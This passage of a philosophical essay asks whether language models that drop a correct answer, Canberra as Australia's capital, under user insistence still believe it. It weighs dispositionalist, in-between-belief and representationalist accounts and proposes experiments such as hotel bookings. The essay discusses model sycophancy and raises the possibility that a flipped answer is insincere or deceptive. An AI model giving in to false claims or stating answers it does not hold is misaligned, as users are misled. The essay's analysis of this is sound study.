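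Schwitzgebel qualifies that praise by citing Sokol and colleagues, who got models to abandon even their answer about the capital of Spain. The stability he describes is therefore much better established for neutral questions than for questions asked under pressure. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), attributing beliefs to early language models is not necessarily productive, but highly capable models behave coherently enough that doing so predicts their behaviour well. However, a model can be coherent in general and still flip its answer on a particular claim.

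Schwitzgebel doesn't think a sharp line separates belief\* from what he calls "wobbly responding". He recommends ascribing belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Someone predicting what the model will answer in a new conversation can reasonably say that it believes\* Canberra is the capital, but shouldn't rely on that description if they want the model to correct the errors of stubborn colleagues.

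### Does deference mask the belief?

If you drop a glass packed in foam, it probably won't break. The glass is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. People's beliefs can be masked too. A dinner guest may praise the soup to the host while still thinking it is dreadful.

Schwitzgebel allows for such cases by holding that the dispositions in a stereotype apply only other things being equal. Joe may be too stingy to admit that he has beer, or may keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Either reason excuses his departure from the stereotype, so the departure doesn't count at all against saying that he believes there is beer in the fridge. If he denies having beer without any outside cause, intention to lie or misunderstanding, it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

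In the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel holds that external pressure ordinarily excuses a departure from the usual pattern of dispositions, because its effects are contained. While a gunman forces Joe to deny having beer, Joe may still silently tell himself that there is some, and he goes back to behaving like a believer once the gunman leaves. But Schwitzgebel doubts that containment can serve as an independent rule for identifying excuses. One has to judge how widely the usual pattern breaks down and how much the breakdown matters in the situations where it occurs.

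This gives a good argument that the model believes throughout that the answer is Canberra. Its departure from the stereotype seems limited to one conversation, since it answers Canberra again in a new one, just as Joe behaves normally again once the gunman leaves. The model has learned sycophancy much as the guest has learned to praise soup out of politeness, so what it says to an insistent user doesn't show what it believes.

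The opposing view is that giving way is part of the model's profile and counts against the belief. A user who says "No, it's Sydney" isn't coercing the model as a gunman would. Being contradicted is one of the ordinary situations in which people show what they believe, which is why Ryle put objecting to contrary statements on his list. Similarly, we wouldn't say that danger masks the bravery of a man who runs from every danger. Also, when fear or politeness excuses a person, most of the person's other dispositions remain in place; the polite guest, for example, still won't order the soup in a restaurant. A model's agreement might leave its other dispositions in place too, but a new conversation can't show this because it starts without the objection.

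The regularity of the deference and its origin in training don't settle the dispute, because good manners are also regular and learned through training. Its origin does weaken one argument for masking. Training also produced the answer "Canberra", so there is no reason on that basis to treat that answer as the model's real opinion and the deference as interference. The fact that the weights stay the same after the user objects doesn't support masking either, because the same weights produce "Canberra" in reply to the plain question and agreement in reply to the insistent user.

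Politeness affects what the guest says to the host and little else, which suggests a better way to decide. If the model's deference affects only what it tells the user about the capital, it resembles politeness. But if it also changes the model's inferences and its actions on behalf of other people, the model has lost its disposition to treat Canberra as the capital, at least for the rest of that conversation.

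### Tests that could separate the two views

An experimenter could make several copies of a conversation in which the model has just agreed that the capital is Sydney, and continue each with a different request.

| Next request | Expected result if the agreement only masks the belief | Expected result if the belief has gone |
|---|---|---|
| "How far is the capital from Melbourne?" | The distance from Canberra | The distance from Sydney |
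| Book a hotel in the capital for a colleague who is not in the conversation | A hotel in Canberra | A hotel in Sydney |
| A new person takes over the keyboard, expresses no opinion and asks which city is the capital | Canberra | Sydney |

Asking where the Australian parliament sits would be a poor test, because the model may have learned that fact separately and could answer correctly without using any belief about the capital. It would also be a mistake for the user to say, "I was only testing you". That would remove the pressure but also withdraw the user's testimony, so a model that had sincerely accepted the testimony would return to Canberra, just as one that had only yielded to pressure would. Having a new person take over removes most of the pressure without withdrawing the testimony.

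A model that measures a distance from Sydney could still be playing along with the user's premise without believing it. Two comparison conversations would help test this. In the first, the user asks the model to suppose, for a game, that the capital is Sydney. The model should then calculate distances from Sydney but still book the real hotel in Canberra. In the second, the model receives convincing evidence that the government has moved the capital to Sydney, which should change both the distance and the booking. If the model's behaviour after pushback resembles its behaviour in the game, that supports the masking view, whereas a closer resemblance to its response to evidence indicates that the agreement is more than politeness.

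Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, use a related comparison for a different purpose. They have models choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model's answers give as most important with its choices. The hotel booking would extend that comparison to claims a model has just given up.

The evidence suggests that the dispute may be resolved differently for different models. When Dutta and colleagues repeated their question in the same conversation, Qwen 3.5 4B usually returned to the right answer, which looks like masking, whereas Llama 3.2 3B rarely did. But this tested only what the models said, and a model could state the right answer and still book the wrong hotel, or get the hotel right and the distance wrong. A dispositionalist would then describe a mixed dispositional profile, which is the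 usual sign of an in-between belief.

### Whether dispositions need a state to explain them

Suppose the tests support masking, and the model still books hotels in Canberra after agreeing that the capital is Sydney. A longer list of the model's dispositions doesn't seem to explain this behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) raise this objection to dispositional accounts of human belief in *Against dispositionalism*.

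Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that beliefs cause behaviour, whereas a disposition causes nothing by itself. A glass does not break from fragility alone; something has to hit it. If the dispositionalist replies that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, that underlying state must be either neural or psychological. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard the neural option as hopeless, because nobody has found general rules linking particular beliefs to particular kinds of brain state. The obvious psychological candidates are mental representations, and a dispositionalist who accepts them has more or less conceded the argument. The remaining option is to deny that beliefs cause anything, but Schwitzgebel accepts that people use beliefs as premises in inference, which is a causal process.

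Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate the point with an old card-sorting experiment. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are much faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain this because a representation of the second instruction contains negations, which take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where those dispositions come from.

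Schwitzgebel allows that something underlies the dispositions. In 2002 he was willing to identify a belief with its underlying state if the laws of nature guaranteed that the state and the right dispositional profile always occurred together, since the identification would then make no difference to who believed what. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that brain states will not meet this condition. Schwitzgebel has since added that a "because" need not refer to a hidden mechanism, since it makes sense to say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He also compares belief with extraversion. Scientists might discover the neural machinery that makes people extraverts, but being an extravert would still consist in acting and feeling like one, and a creature with different machinery could be one too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this comparison concedes too much, because they accept that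 personality traits help us predict what people do but deny that traits belong in a causal explanation of it.

Part of Schwitzgebel's reply is caution. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. In an earlier blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that if cognitive science ever identified the structure a person has when they believe their daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day.

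Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that the four numbers in the Canberra profile do not explain the fall from 98 to 25. It is less clear that belief must explain it. Suppose two models have this profile, and each starts with an internal state that encodes Canberra as the capital. When the models agree to Sydney, that state stays the same in one model but changes to encode Sydney in the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have good reason to say that only the model with the unchanged state still believes the capital is Canberra. Schwitzgebel would have to say that the models believe\* the same thing, as long as they would respond alike in every situation, including when booking hotels. He could fairly add that they probably wouldn't, because such a large internal difference should affect some inference or action.

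## In-between belief

If a model books the hotel in Canberra but measures distances from Sydney, a dispositionalist can decline to give a yes-or-no answer about whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. Schwitzgebel (2001) argues in *In-Between Believing* that people are often in such states, neither quite believing a claim nor quite failing to believe it.

### Fading knowledge and divided conduct

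Schwitzgebel's simplest case is forgetting. In his first year at university, a student called Konstantin lived across the hall, and Schwitzgebel fully believed that Konstantin had a particular surname. By eighty, Schwitzgebel will have forgotten him entirely. In the years between, he will remember the surname in some situations and not in others, and it would be odd to pick one moment at which the belief disappears. In 2002 he gave another example, an old telephone number that he could once recite easily, then recalled only with effort, and later only with a prompt. His confidence doesn't sink smoothly as this happens, because he may be very confident of the number with the right prompt and have no idea without it.

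The best-known case is Juliet, from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. But an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white one. Her grading shows the same bias, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a job applicant is clever if the applicant is black. She may know that she has these biases. We can reasonably say that she believes the races are equally intelligent if we want to predict which side she will take in a debate, while a black student warning another about her class could fairly say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is adequate as a careful general description.

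Juliet's case only partly resembles an answer flip, because her conduct conflicts with considered statements that all agree, whereas a model that flips contradicts its own statements. Geraldine, from the 2002 paper, is a closer match. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies that he has any such problem, and she defends him when her husband worries. But when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials, and in a certain mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel holds that while she is at work, thinking about a client's account, she is in between believing that he smokes and not believing it.

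He supports this by comparing belief with other broad traits. His computer is almost always stable, but tends to be unstable after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Someone can likewise act as a believer would in some circumstances but not in others. He thinks the point holds even if dispositionalism is false. If belief is an inner state with a certain role, a state may fill only part of the role, and if belief is a matter of interpretation, behaviour may fit an interpretation only partly. *Vague beliefs and reasoning* (Keefe, 2026) also argues that borderline beliefs are pervasive, and that recognising them helps to explain how people ought to reason.

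### Judgement and standing belief

Schwitzgebel distinguishes belief, a standing condition, from occurrent judgement, the event of affirming a claim at a particular time. His 2008 draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* points out that English marks the difference. We can say that Corina is running and then that she has stopped, but we don't say that Armando "is believing" that New York may not exist in 200 years. Armando still believes it when he is thinking about something else.

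People who judge that something is true usually come to believe it. Someone who learns that John has replaced Georgia as head of department will at once be disposed to take questions to John, leave forms in his box and look for him in the head's office. But a judgement doesn't always bring all the dispositions that usually accompany it. Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work has closed for a month, and immediately realises that he needs another route. Yet he drives towards the bridge the next morning, and again the morning after.

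The model's answer of "Canberra" and its later agreement to "Sydney" are each at most a judgement, or whatever lesser event takes the place of judgement in a language model. So both replies could be sincere without either establishing a standing belief. To find out whether the model has come to believe that the capital is Sydney, we need to know how much else changed with the answer, as much else changes when someone hears about John and Georgia.

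Ben's judgement fades overnight, whereas the model's agreement stays in the transcript and can affect every later reply in that conversation. Schwitzgebel allows that dispositions can be fleeting. Perhaps Ben briefly has all the dispositions of someone who believes the bridge is closed, so that he fully believes it as he reads the email and then lapses into an in-between state. Similarly, a model might match the profile of someone who believes the answer is Sydney for the length of one conversation and still be in between across all its conversations.

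Schwitzgebel can agree with readers who feel that the model surely *knows* the capital, whatever it tells the user. He prefers to say that Ben knows throughout that the bridge is closed, because he takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief to be a tendency, and one can have the capacity without the tendency. Most philosophers reject this because they hold that knowing a claim requires believing it. But if Schwitzgebel is right, the model's good record on plain questions could show that it knows the answer without showing that it believes it.

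### Four things in-between belief is not

The first is our own ignorance. Schwitzgebel argues that we could know everything about how Geraldine would think, feel and act, and still have no reason to say simply that she believes or that she doesn't. He isn't claiming that she has a real belief nobody can discover. With actual models, we should often admit for now that we don't know, instead of calling the belief in-between. Until someone checks what a particular model books and infers after a flip, we don't know whether its profile is mixed.

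Suspended judgement is also different, because a person who suspends judgement about the capital declines to name one, while the flipping model names a city each time. Suspending judgement can still lead to an in-between state, but for a different reason. *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief* considers a sceptic who withholds judgement on whether a carriage is coming and can still act, perhaps skilfully. The sceptic lacks an important part of the usual profile of belief, and that may be enough to put them in between.

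A steady, middling credence does not explain the model's answers, although it is the alternative that most tempts people who work with probabilities. The model answers Canberra 98 times in 100 when nobody objects and 25 times in 100 when a user insists on Sydney. If half its conversations contain such a user, it answers Canberra about 62 times in 100 overall, which looks like a credence of roughly 0.6. But a system with a steady credence of 0.6 ought to be unsure in every condition, and it would hedge or offer to check. If it named cities in proportion to its credence, it would say Canberra about 60 times in 100 whether or not anybody objected. If it always named the likelier city, it would say Canberra every time.

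The same difference appears in bets. A gambler with a credence of 0.6 will pay up to 60 cents, both before and after the objection, for a ticket that is worth a dollar if Canberra is the capital. If the flipping model's bets followed its answers, it would pay up to 98 cents before the objection and no more than 25 after. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about Geraldine. She is disposed to be quite confident of one thing in some situations and of its opposite in others, which is nothing like being unsure who will win an election.

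Some flips probably do come from middling credences, as when models reversed their near-guesses about hotel reviews.

Finally, one might say that the model believes both that the capital is Canberra and that it is Sydney. Schwitzgebel thinks this is impossible if "believes" means fully believes, because nobody can closely match two profiles that conflict. A firm believer in Sydney would not answer Canberra to 98 plain questions in 100. To make the double ascription intelligible, we would have to add when the model acts on which belief, and by then we would have restated the profile. (A mind could still store two contradictory representations. For Schwitzgebel, storing a representation isn't enough for belief.)

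### Degrees of belief that shift

A steady credence of 0.6 is easy to refute, but a defender of credences doesn't have to say that the credence is steady. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, suggests that an in-between state may just be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* works this out. Write D(*p* | *b*) for a subject's confidence in *p* given background information *b*. A subject has many such conditional degrees at once, and the active one is the one whose *b* matches the subject's current information. For the model, if answers reveal degrees of belief,

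D(Canberra | plain question) = 0.98

D(Canberra | the user asserts Sydney) = 0.25.

Both are true of the model all along. The user's remark makes the second one active.

Rowbottom describes a second way of shifting, in which the information stays fixed and a mood or fear changes the value. His example is Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who feels sure that God exists at the birth of a child but finds the belief foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house. A language model carries no mood from one reply to the next outside the text, so its shifts all seem to be of the first kind, and in that respect the proposal suits models better than people.

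Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view cannot describe a person's general attitude, such as whether Juliet believes in equality while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of nothing in particular. He also objects that Juliet can display both attitudes at once, for instance by undervaluing a black student's essay while agreeing with its conclusion that the races are equal. Rowbottom replies that degrees of belief need to shift only when something triggers a change, so Juliet can have a definite degree of belief while mowing. He adds that we ordinarily report the degree of belief a person has when calm, and that doing so does not mislead us. As for the essay, he doubts that anyone could tell a real simultaneous conflict from a rapid alternation. He claims only that shifting is one credible explanation of some of these cases.

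For a model, the calm value would presumably be its answer to the plain question, which makes it a believer at 0.98. This is a reasonable convention, but only a convention, because a model computes only in response to text and the plain question is one text among many, whereas Juliet spends most of her life away from the triggers. Rapid alternation is less far-fetched in a model than in Juliet, because the text the model works from changes with every word it writes.

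The main difficulty is the assumption that the model's answers reveal its degrees of belief. Rowbottom sketches a subjective notion of evidence, on which a remark is evidence for a claim, for a given subject, whenever it raises that subject's confidence in the claim. If we read confidence off the model's answers, any pressure that changes its answer counts as evidence for the model, and we could never discover that it had merely given in. Rowbottom's own source suggests a remedy. He follows Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. The hotel booking is therefore relevant here too. If the model consistently books Canberra after saying Sydney, its confidence in Canberra never fell to 0.25. If it consistently books Sydney, Rowbottom's description fits, and the model has temporarily changed its mind. The in-between view is needed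 when the model's bookings and inferences favour different cities in the same conversation, because no single degree of belief then fits them all.

Rowbottom also objects to the example of Konstantin. Even in his first year, Schwitzgebel could not have recalled the name when blind drunk, so if failing to remember in some possible context is enough for an in-between state, every belief is in between. Schwitzgebel can answer that drunkenness excuses the failure. But the objection still has some force for language models. Sokol and colleagues eventually got every model they tested to abandon claims such as "the Earth is round". If giving up a claim once after twenty turns of argument counted against believing it, no model would believe anything.

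### Conflict and the first person

Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, objects that the in-between account misses the psychological conflict in someone like Juliet and is wrong about what people may say of their own beliefs. Juliet would say "I believe that the races are equal", which isn't quite right on Schwitzgebel's view. Borgoni thinks that in relevant cases the person has two contradictory beliefs.

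Schwitzgebel admits that his view can sound unnatural. He can also describe a good deal of conflict, as he does with the undervalued essay. But such descriptions don't fully answer Borgoni's objection. Juliet may well be in conflict with herself, whereas a man of five foot eleven, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, is not in conflict with himself about his height.

The flipping model is probably not in conflict with itself. It answers Canberra in the new conversation and agrees to Sydney in the other, and neither conversation shows any tension between the two answers. Borgoni's objection to Schwitzgebel is therefore weaker here than it is for people. It would matter more for replies that both correct and affirm the same false statement.

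Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, takes the first-person point further. For Archer, to believe something is to take it to be true, as shown when people deliberate about what to believe or ask themselves whether they believe it. She concludes that Juliet believes what she says and also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with it. This account settles Juliet's case because her sincere statements agree, but the model's statements conflict, so someone must first determine which of them is sincere before the account can settle what the model believes.

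### A label or an answer

A reader may suspect that "in between" is only a new name for the puzzle, since it is still hard to say what the model believes.

Schwitzgebel would reply that a description of the subject's whole profile answers the question as fully as possible. It covers where the subject matches the stereotype for the belief, where it departs from it, whether the departures follow a familiar pattern, and which of them matter for the purpose at hand. He writes in the 2002 paper, "Once all the relevant dispositions have been made clear, the case is closed". He is referring only to the question of what someone really believes, and he leaves room for research into why they have a mixed profile.

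This seems right about the model's pattern of dispositions, but it seems to give the label too much credit. Calling the model "in between" doesn't by itself let us predict what it will do. The label is informative only if evidence could overturn it, and some evidence would. A model that gave way only in what it said to the insistent user, and relied on Canberra in everything else, would not be in between.

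Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason not to say that people believe whatever they sincerely judge to be true. He worries that this would make it too easy for them to think themselves free of racism once they have the right opinions. Developers could become similarly complacent about their models by asking them only neutral questions.

### Ragged splits and regular ones

Schwitzgebel expects the patterns in real human cases to be unstable and to resist sharp distinctions. Nobody could predict exactly which remark will surprise Juliet. A flip that comes from training might be much more regular. For example, a model might always answer Canberra unless the user names another city, and then always give that city instead.

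One can argue that this makes the model's state more determinate, because anyone who knows the rule can predict every reply, and people ascribe beliefs largely in order to predict. We also accept other generalisations that have clear exceptions. Schwitzgebel's own example is that traffic in Los Angeles slows at around five on weekdays. That generalisation still holds even though traffic doesn't slow then on public holidays. By the same reasoning, we could say that the model believes Canberra is the capital, and list the exception.

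The opposing argument is that the split remains even if it is regular enough to describe exactly. Schwitzgebel imagines a man, Tim, who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. We can predict Tim's behaviour from the day of the week, but it is still wrong to call him simply stubborn. The holiday exception is harmless because holidays are few and nobody's view of rush hour depends on them. The response to contradiction is more central to belief than holidays are to traffic, and Schwitzgebel would reject any excuse that made the generalisation useless.

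The second argument is better. The regularity settles only which rule the model follows, "answer Canberra unless the user names a rival", and a model could follow that rule perfectly without making it any clearer that it believes Canberra is the capital. The first argument is appealing because in some cases the exception is narrow as well as regular. Schwitzgebel agrees that a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that the floor will hold him. The trembling is a narrow departure, and the man doesn't otherwise reason like someone who thinks the floor is unsafe. Juliet's departures are broad and include many judgements about particular people, and a model's flips could be just as broad even if they were entirely regular.

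### Flipping in 5% of cases and in 75%

Most published flip rates are averages over questions, so a model with a 75% rate might always give up three-quarters of its answers under pressure and never give up the rest. We should say that such a model fully believes some claims and is in between about others, and that its average describes neither group.

If a model abandons the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia in only 5 of 100 conversations with an insistent user, it still believes the claim. Its dispositions match the stereotype almost everywhere, including under direct contradiction, and the five failures look like slips. It may lose the belief for a while in those conversations, but it still has the belief in general. The verdict would be different if all five failures came when the answer mattered most, such as when the model was about to spend someone's money, because Schwitzgebel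 weighs the importance of a departure from the stereotype as well as its breadth.

A model that switches its answer to Sydney 75% of the time should, by default, be judged in between believing and not believing that the capital is Canberra. It is not close to believing that the capital is Sydney, since it returns to Canberra in a new conversation and might have adopted Melbourne just as readily if the user had named that. Evidence that the switching is limited to what the model says could justify attributing full belief in Canberra. A model that says Sydney 75 times in 100 but always books hotels in Canberra when asked for one in the capital is a better candidate for that belief than a model that says Sydney only 30 times but books hotels there when it does. The boundary between in-between and full belief is vague, so no exact percentage marks it.

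## Belief as a stored representation

Suppose a model books a hotel in Canberra just after agreeing that Australia's capital is Sydney. A dispositionalist adds the booking to the model's dispositional profile, while a representationalist wants to know which internal state produced it, because behaviour that looks mixed may come from one definite state or from two.

### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known representational account in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner language, and that believing something means having an inner sentence with that meaning and using it in the way characteristic of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a robot whose memory contains a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O. When someone asks what elements water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines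 it with others and produces an answer. Fodor chose sentences because thoughts seem to have reusable parts. For example, anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can also think that dogs are resplendent and cats are insipid.

Other representationalists think that some inner representations are more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, while changing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were until somebody works out the consequences. So a model with sentence-like representations might switch its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney, but still measure distances to the capital from Canberra because it hadn't drawn the inference. A dispositionalist would see a mixed profile and perhaps an in-between belief, whereas a representationalist could say that the model had definitely changed its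 belief but hadn't yet worked out all the consequences.

Content alone doesn't make a state a belief. A person can hope, fear or suppose that the capital is Sydney, and on Fodor's view all these attitudes involve the same inner sentence. Representationalists often describe the difference between attitudes with an image of boxes, which Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Fodor developed. A person believes the sentences in the "belief box" and wants those in the "desire box" to be true. The boxes stand for roles, not places in the brain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the image because it suggests that a mind keeps all its beliefs in one store, which representationalism doesn't require.

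The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides a belief's causal role into input conditions (what typically causes someone to acquire or revise it), output conditions (what actions it typically causes) and internal conditions (how it interacts with other mental states). A state representing Canberra as Australia's capital should therefore change when the model is told that the government has moved, help produce travel plans, and combine with what the model represents about distances. A bare "Are you sure?" is an odd cause of belief revision, though it sometimes has this effect on people too.

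### Contradictory beliefs

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He had apparently never considered the three beliefs together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such cases by fragmentation, the hypothesis that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores, which may contradict one another. The contradiction lasts because the mind retrieves the beliefs at different times and for different purposes. On their account Juliet, the professor with biased reactions, has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one. She uses the egalitarian belief in speech and deliberate planning, while the racist one affects her less considered behaviour.

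A dispositionalist cannot say that the model believes both answers, because the two dispositional profiles conflict. But a system can store two conflicting representations, just as a drawer can hold two conflicting maps.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also deny that the examples of in-between belief lack a definite answer. They think the descriptions leave out too much. When someone can no longer recall a neighbour's surname, either the memory has gone or the person has trouble reaching it, and tests of recall and recognition could help to tell which. Stored representations can vary in how easy they are to reach and in how many situations they are available. The distinction between storage and access is useful, but it doesn't remove vagueness, because if a belief must be available for use, someone still has to specify how available it must be.

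The word "stored" is also ambiguous for a language model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, whatever they encode about Canberra survives every flip. If that were enough for belief, we could say without measuring anything that the model believed throughout that Canberra was the capital, even if its replies, inferences and bookings had all switched to Sydney.

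The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from the text of a conversation, so they could have occurrent beliefs by Helton's standard even if the fixed representations in their weights are not beliefs. On that view, the state to examine after a flip is in the activations, which the model computes from its weights and the conversation together.

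### Four standards for a belief representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth. This is a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

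**Accuracy.** The tags should be mostly right on questions we expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. The capital of Australia is a good test question because the answer is settled and widely published. One wrong tag after pushback would not disqualify the representation, since believers make mistakes. But if pushback made the tags wrong on a large share of ordinary facts, the representation would fail this standard in conversations with pushback.

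**Coherence.** The tags should be close to logically consistent, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to compound sentences. If "The capital is Sydney" comes out true after pushback, "The capital is Canberra" should come out false. If the readings are degrees of confidence, the two should add up to at most 1, so 0.9 for Canberra and 0.8 for Sydney would be incoherent.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the tags should work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. An experimenter studying flips would also want the same method to work in both calm and hostile conversations. If hostile conversations needed a separately trained probe, a difference between the two readings might come from the probes.

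**Use.** The model should tend to use the representation as a believer uses a belief. Suppose a user going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter alters the model's activations to shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches from recommending the umbrella to recommending the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice.

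None of these standards concerns change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that perhaps some beliefs ought to survive new information within a conversation, but they leave the question open. A model could therefore flip its answer without any evidence and meet all four standards before and after the flip. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* are stricter on this point because they include stability.

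Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are also stricter than Fodor's account because they require a representation to be useful to the people studying the model. A state that worked exactly like a belief but that nobody could measure or interpret would not qualify. This requirement is sensible as advice for researchers but much less plausible as a claim about what belief is, because people had beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain.

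### Four possible findings

Suppose an experimenter can reliably read a model's representations and does so just after the model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Finding | Verdict it seems to support |
|---|---|
| The model still represents Canberra as the capital | It believes Canberra throughout and says something it does not believe |
| The model now represents Sydney as the capital | It has changed its mind |
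| The model stores both claims, and the prompt determines which one guides the reply | It has two contradictory beliefs |
| No state meets the standards well enough | It believes neither |

#### Canberra survives

The standard of use makes it unclear whether this is insincerity, as it appears to be. The representation of Canberra failed to guide the model's answer to the question on which it bears most directly, and perhaps it no longer guides anything. The probe may be picking up a trace of the model's earlier answer, which is still in the transcript, or some property that usually accompanies truth, such as being what most people believe. An experimenter could alter the surviving state to test whether it still affects what the model does. If the apology, the hotel booking and the distance given from Melbourne all stay the same, the state carries information that the experimenter can read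 but the model does not use.

The state might instead have stopped guiding the answer but still guide other behavior. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as a truthful one, so a false answer doesn't show that the model isn't using the true belief. If altering the state makes the model book a hotel in another city instead of Canberra, the model is still relying on that state, and the conclusion that its answer was insincere is well supported.

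In the remaining case, the state survives but does not affect the reply. Herrmann and Levinstein's wording does not settle whether it still counts as a belief, because their standards apply to a model's general way of representing truth, which the model need only "tend" to use. A representation could meet that standard across thousands of sentences and still have no effect on one reply. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would point to Ben, who drives towards the closed bridge because, on their account, he fails to retrieve a belief that he still has. The model may likewise have a belief about Canberra that it cannot retrieve under pressure.

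To support that comparison, a representationalist must show that the same state could guide the model again. The evidence has to come from the same conversation, for instance from how the model answers after a new person takes over the keyboard. If nothing in that conversation would make the model use the state again, the state isn't a belief there, even if a probe can read it clearly.

#### Sydney replaces Canberra

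A model that says Australia's capital is "Sydney" must contain something that leads to that word, so we should expect to find a representation of Sydney. That representation might encode only what the user has said, or what the model is about to write. To count as a belief that Sydney is the capital, it should also affect how far the model says the capital is from Melbourne and which city it picks when booking a hotel in the capital. It should not appear in the same form when the user merely asks the model to suppose, for a game, that Sydney is the capital. If the representation meets both conditions, the model has changed its mind about the capital.

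#### Both claims are stored

A model has to represent the claim that Sydney is the capital just to process the user's objection, and its training text presumably includes that claim as a common mistake, but neither fact makes the claim one of the model's beliefs. The model would have contradictory beliefs only if its representation of the claim guided its plans and inferences, as a belief does, whenever the prompt evoked it.

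Double storage also seems to posit too many beliefs to explain most flips. The model might have agreed to Melbourne if the user had named it, and it seems unlikely that the model stores a separate mistaken belief for every city a user could mention. A simpler explanation is that it stores Canberra and tends to adopt whatever answer the user supplies, which fits Tran's finding that a supplied answer largely determines what a model says next. Double storage would be more plausible for a model that offered Sydney when the user objected without naming a city, and that accepted Sydney but never Melbourne. Even then, the model might only be choosing the most likely alternative. Juliet's case is different because nobody has to supply the racist belief each time it affects her.

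#### No state meets the standards

In that case, Herrmann and Levinstein say, attributing beliefs to the model would be unhelpful, or much less helpful. This is weaker than saying that the model has no beliefs. They allow that a model might track truth using different mechanisms for different subjects, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them. Failures of uniformity may also disappear as researchers' methods improve. If the model really has no belief representation of any kind, that result has little to do with its flipping answers.

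### Representing without acting

Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether language models represent the world from whether they have the dispositions to act that belief requires. They are confident that models do represent the world, and argue that models meet each of the conditions they take from several philosophical theories of representation. These conditions require internal states to carry information about the world, cause the system's outputs, support recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, and altering those activations changed its moves as expected.

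Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, break a large task into steps, test their work and revise a plan when it fails. This looks a good deal like acting on beliefs, although the user sets the goal and each session ordinarily starts with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, without any real weighing of values. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and ask whether internal representations that don't stably guide behaviour across prompts can count as beliefs.

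One reply is that the model has a steady goal of pleasing the user, so its changing answers are evidence that it is lying. For a representationalist, measurement could refute this reply. If the model is lying, its representation of Canberra should persist after the answer flips and keep affecting something besides the answer.

Their worry about instability also seems too general to decide the Canberra case. A representation might guide nearly all of a model's travel plans and lose its influence only when a user asserts a different answer. People's beliefs lose their influence in some circumstances too, as Ben's does on the way to work. The worry is serious if the representation no longer influences anything in the conversation, or if trivial changes of wording remove its influence even without pushback from the user.

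### Whether behaviour has to come first

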